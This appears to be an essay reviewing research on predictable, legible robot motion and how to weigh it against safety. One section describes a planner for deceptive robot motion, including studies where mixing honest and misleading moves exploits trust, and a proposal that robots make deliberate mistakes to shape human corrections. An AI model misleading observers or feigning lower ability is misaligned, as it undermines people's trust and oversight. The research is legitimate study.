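*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) also lists legibility separately from safety, as one of eight principles for robots that move among people. It treats seven as extra objectives, and the eighth, context, determines how much weight each one gets. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than usual.

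Being separate from safety isn't enough to make a property deserve its own objective, since a robot's colour is also separate from its safety. Pagliarani and colleagues give the further reason that people can't trust a robot they have to watch all the time, even if it is safe and does its job. But constant watching is a burden, so someone who cares only about burdens and harms could accept this reason too. The two sides may then agree about why anticipation matters and disagree only about whether engineers can rely on a harm model to account for it.

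*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers AI in general, argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance because trust, liability, human control, alignment and safety all depend on it. It illustrates this with six self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but fail in different patterns. An owner whose car fails only in fog can leave it at home on foggy days, but she can't avoid failures that follow no pattern.

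But the paper is mainly about predicting whether a system will succeed, not how it will move. It is more relevant to a passenger who wants to know before a trip whether the car will arrive safely than to a pedestrian who wants to know which way it is about to turn. Its argument therefore supports telling people where a robot is likely to fail more strongly than it supports exaggerating the robot's reaching motions. The paper also says that predicting everything a system does is not always practical or desirable, since people often use AI to get results they could not have produced themselves.

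### Anticipation as something people are owed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that algorithms with social functions should be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this with the rule that judges follow precedent. Courts stick to old decisions even when they could make better ones, so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will enforce them. In their view, the law should give people a predictable environment in which to run their own lives, and doesn't have to find the best arrangement for society.

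The main example is a bank's lending software, but the reasoning also applies to delivery robots on a pavement. If pedestrians can't tell where the robots will go, they can't decide freely how to use the pavement, even if the robots always stop in time.

Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, provide a philosophical basis for this concern, although they don't argue for legible movement. They draw on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily with her choices, even if they never use it. Pettit's example is a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. Pareto and Coeckelbergh apply the idea to care robots and ask who decides how the robots are used and who benefits.

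The same idea can be extended to movement. Patients might keep to the edge of a corridor because a robot could turn towards them at any time. The robot has never touched anyone, but its owner now effectively decides how the patients use the corridor. A model that counted only injuries and lost time would leave this out.

Predictability alone would not give the patients their freedom back, though. Pedestrians can easily anticipate a delivery robot that always takes the middle of the pavement and never gives way, but they have still lost the use of that space. If people have a right to control over shared space, they also need a say in where the robots go.

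People also put up with dogs and toddlers, which are much harder to predict than most robots. But a toddler has her own right to use the pavement, whereas a company chose to put its robot there and profits from it. The company therefore owes pedestrians more consideration than they can demand of a toddler, though we can't infer from this how much more.

### Reasons to give anticipation its own objective

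Even if being anticipated matters only because it prevents harm, designers have a good reason to make it a separate objective, because models of harm are incomplete. Suppose a planner estimates that an ambiguous reach leads someone to put a hand in the wrong place once in 10,000 times, and the true rate is once in 1,000. If clarity counts only through this estimate, it gets a tenth of the weight it should have. Similarly, engineers keep a safe distance between people and machines partly because they don't fully trust their collision models.

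If being anticipated is a separate objective, designers need a model of how people predict the robot's actions. That model can be wrong, but researchers can test it by asking people to guess what the robot will do, and they can do this much sooner than they could count rare injuries.

Human control is another reason, because people can prevent a robot's mistake only if they see it coming. The evidence that legible movement helps with this is weak so far. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it made no significant difference to how well people judged when to correct the robot arm. Participants missed fewer necessary corrections in the second half of the session, which suggests that practice with the robot helped. But they were also getting used to the task, so they may not have been anticipating the robot any better.

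Participants in that study had 64 attempts in which to learn the robot's habits. Passers-by get no such practice and never agreed to learn anything. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) call people who "happen to be there" "incidentally copresent persons", and *Peek into the 'White-Box'* calls bystanders non-obligated participants. An employer pays its staff for the time they spend learning, but a delivery company can't pay everyone on a street.

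This last argument would still apply if harm models became perfect. When a delivery robot skips a small detour that would have made its path clear, the company saves time, but strangers have to pay more attention to the robot. A company that minimises its own costs has no reason to count that extra effort, however accurately it could predict it. A separate requirement makes designers consider those strangers even when they aren't the customers.

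### Harmful habits and conflicting expectations

A machine can be easy to anticipate and still injure people, which is why Pagliarani and colleagues also require evidence of safety. If everyone knows that an arm swings out at head height on every third cycle, its owner knows too and could stop it. The owner might still blame an injured worker for not ducking, because everyone knew what the arm would do.

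A harder objection is that people expect different things. Dragan argues in her doctoral thesis that a robot must therefore adapt to whoever is watching. A robot can do this for one person making tea, but not for 50 people crossing a station at once.

Suppose 90 locals in a station expect robots to keep left, and 10 visitors expect them to keep right. If a robot keeps left and gives no early signal, 90% of people guess its side correctly, but every visitor is wrong. If it shifts towards its side early, in a way that 85% of each group understands, overall accuracy falls to 85%, but accuracy among visitors rises to 85%. A designer who maximised the overall figure would choose the behaviour that fails every visitor. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal this failure.

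Disability makes averages even less useful, because a blind person gets no information from a robot's curved path, however well sighted people understand it. Francis and colleagues say a robot's priorities should depend on context, including culture and differences in people's abilities and backgrounds. Pagliarani and colleagues want a robot to apply its more cautious safety limits when it can't tell how vulnerable someone is.

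Some expectations are also unfair. *What's appropriate?!*, an article on robots in public spaces, asks whether robots should follow social norms that are oppressive or discriminatory. If people in a crowded station habitually make wheelchair users wait, a robot that learned from them would do the same, and most people would find it predictable. Designers can use people's expectations to decide how a robot shows its next move without making it copy their unfair habits.

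### The same mathematics can mislead people

A robot that can calculate what a person will believe can also choose a movement that makes her believe something false. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used the same observer model as in the work on legibility and reversed the aim. Their planner looks for the movement that keeps belief in the real goal as low as possible:

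$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

With only two possible goals, this is the same as making the wrong goal look as likely as possible. In the two-cup example, a hand going to the right-hand cup could first move one unit to the left. The observer would then be 77% sure that it was going to the left-hand cup. The whole path would be 6.66 units long, which is 33% longer than the direct one. Moving one unit to the right first, which signals the true goal, would add only 9%.

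The planner can also deceive people by making the two goals look equally likely for as long as possible, or by alternating between signalling one and the other. In an online test with 313 usable responses, exaggerating towards the wrong goal deceived people most, followed by staying ambiguous. The method also worked in videos of a real robot arm. Some viewers were misled because they expected the robot to be efficient, and thought it would not have started to the left if it wanted the bottle on the right. Legible movement also relies on people expecting efficiency.

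To see how people react to being deceived, the researchers had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and then deceived them. Afterwards, people rated it a better opponent but trusted it significantly less. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. The other five did not, and three of them gave another reason for the movement, such as that the arm had to stretch. People may therefore not notice when a robot deliberately misleads them.

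The most worrying result came from a six-round test of repeated deception, with 51 usable responses. A robot that always signalled the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round, but people then began to see through it. A robot that mixed misleading movements with honest ones fooled people more often overall, because the honest rounds kept them believing its signals. Legible movement can therefore build trust that a robot later exploits.

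Observer models are still useful, because a robot that ignores how people interpret it can mislead them by accident, as the arm with functional motion did in the tea study. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and so avoid misleading people unintentionally.

Whether a robot can gain by misleading people depends on what its designer rewards. If the reward is how strongly an observer believes in the robot's actual goal, the robot can't raise it by making her believe in the wrong one. If the reward is her trust, her comfort or how rarely she interferes, misleading her may be the easiest way to raise it. Wang and colleagues come close to proposing such deception when they suggest that designers consider having a very competent robot make occasional, deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, so that people make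 fewer unnecessary corrections. The mistakes would do this by giving people a false picture of the robot's ability.

Views about why anticipation matters also differ on harmless deception. Dragan and colleagues mention that a robot could trick physiotherapy patients into pushing harder than they realise. If anticipation matters only because it prevents harm, the trick is unobjectionable when it speeds recovery. But patients should at least agree to it beforehand if they are owed an accurate idea of what the machine is doing.

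### A weight, a limit or a ranking

Designers who treat being anticipated as a separate objective can give it a weight, limit how surprising the machine may be, or rank it below safety. Which method they choose can matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose a driverless car is passing parked vehicles when a child runs out. The car can brake in its lane, as people nearby would expect, or brake and swerve into the next lane.

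The table gives invented figures for a clear emergency, a milder one and an ordinary manoeuvre. Surprise runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means exactly what people nearby expect. The risk figures already include the danger a swerve creates for others.

| Situation | Choice | Chance of hitting someone | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergency | Brake in lane | 20% | 0.1 |
| Clear emergency | Brake and swerve | 1% | 0.9 |
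| Milder emergency | Brake in lane | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Milder emergency | Brake and swerve | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Passing a parked van | Pull out early | Below 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| Passing a parked van | Pull out late | Below 1 in a million | 0.6 |

**A weight.** Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting someone and 2 points for the time lost by pulling out early, and multiplies surprise by a weight of 10. The car then pulls out early for the van, because the total penalty is 4 points, compared with 6 for pulling out late. In the clear emergency it swerves, because the penalty is 19 points for swerving and 201 for braking in lane. In the milder emergency, the penalty is 10 points for swerving and 6 for braking in lane. The car therefore stays in its lane to avoid surprising anyone, which makes it five times as likely to hit the child. A weight below 5 would prevent this,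 but the car would then pull out late for the van.

If the designer sets a limit that forbids any movement with a surprise score above 0.5, the car pulls out early for the van but can't swerve for the child in either emergency. Dragan and Srinivasa's cap on exaggerated movement is a limit of this kind, and it works well for an arm reaching for a cup. A car would need an exemption for emergencies, and its software would have to recognise them correctly. If the software reacted to something that wasn't there, the exemption would allow the car to swerve for no reason.

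If safety always ranks above being anticipated, the car swerves in both emergencies. But two movements hardly ever have exactly the same estimated risk, so a strict ranking leaves almost no role for anticipation. The car might pull out late for the van to cut the risk from 1.1 to 1.0 in ten million, or weave as its estimates changed. The designer therefore has to treat very small risks as equal, for example all those below one in a million. Both ways of passing the van then count as safe, and the car chooses the one people expect. In an emergency, neither option is below the threshold, so the car takes the less dangerous one.

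The ranking with a threshold handles all three situations best, and it is close to what Pagliarani and colleagues propose for the hospital humanoid. Their robot may take an action only if a cautious estimate of its safety margin is above zero, and otherwise switches to a fallback its designers have defined. Within those bounds, designers adjust the balance between predictable movement and speed. A weight suits this part of the decision, because if anticipation always outranked efficiency, an arm would make long detours for tiny gains in clarity.

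The threshold can also cause surprises. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety system that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly, and they want safety to shape ordinary movement from the start. A car that slows early beside parked vehicles will swerve less often when a child runs out.

A swerve can also be predictable. A driver who saw the child would expect it, although the driver behind might not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its individual moves but had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to win. People who share a road with a driverless car may likewise be unable to predict a particular swerve, but they can learn that the car puts avoiding people first and otherwise drives as they expect. They would find it much harder to learn from experience what to expect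 of a car that trades a child's safety against avoiding surprise at a fixed rate.
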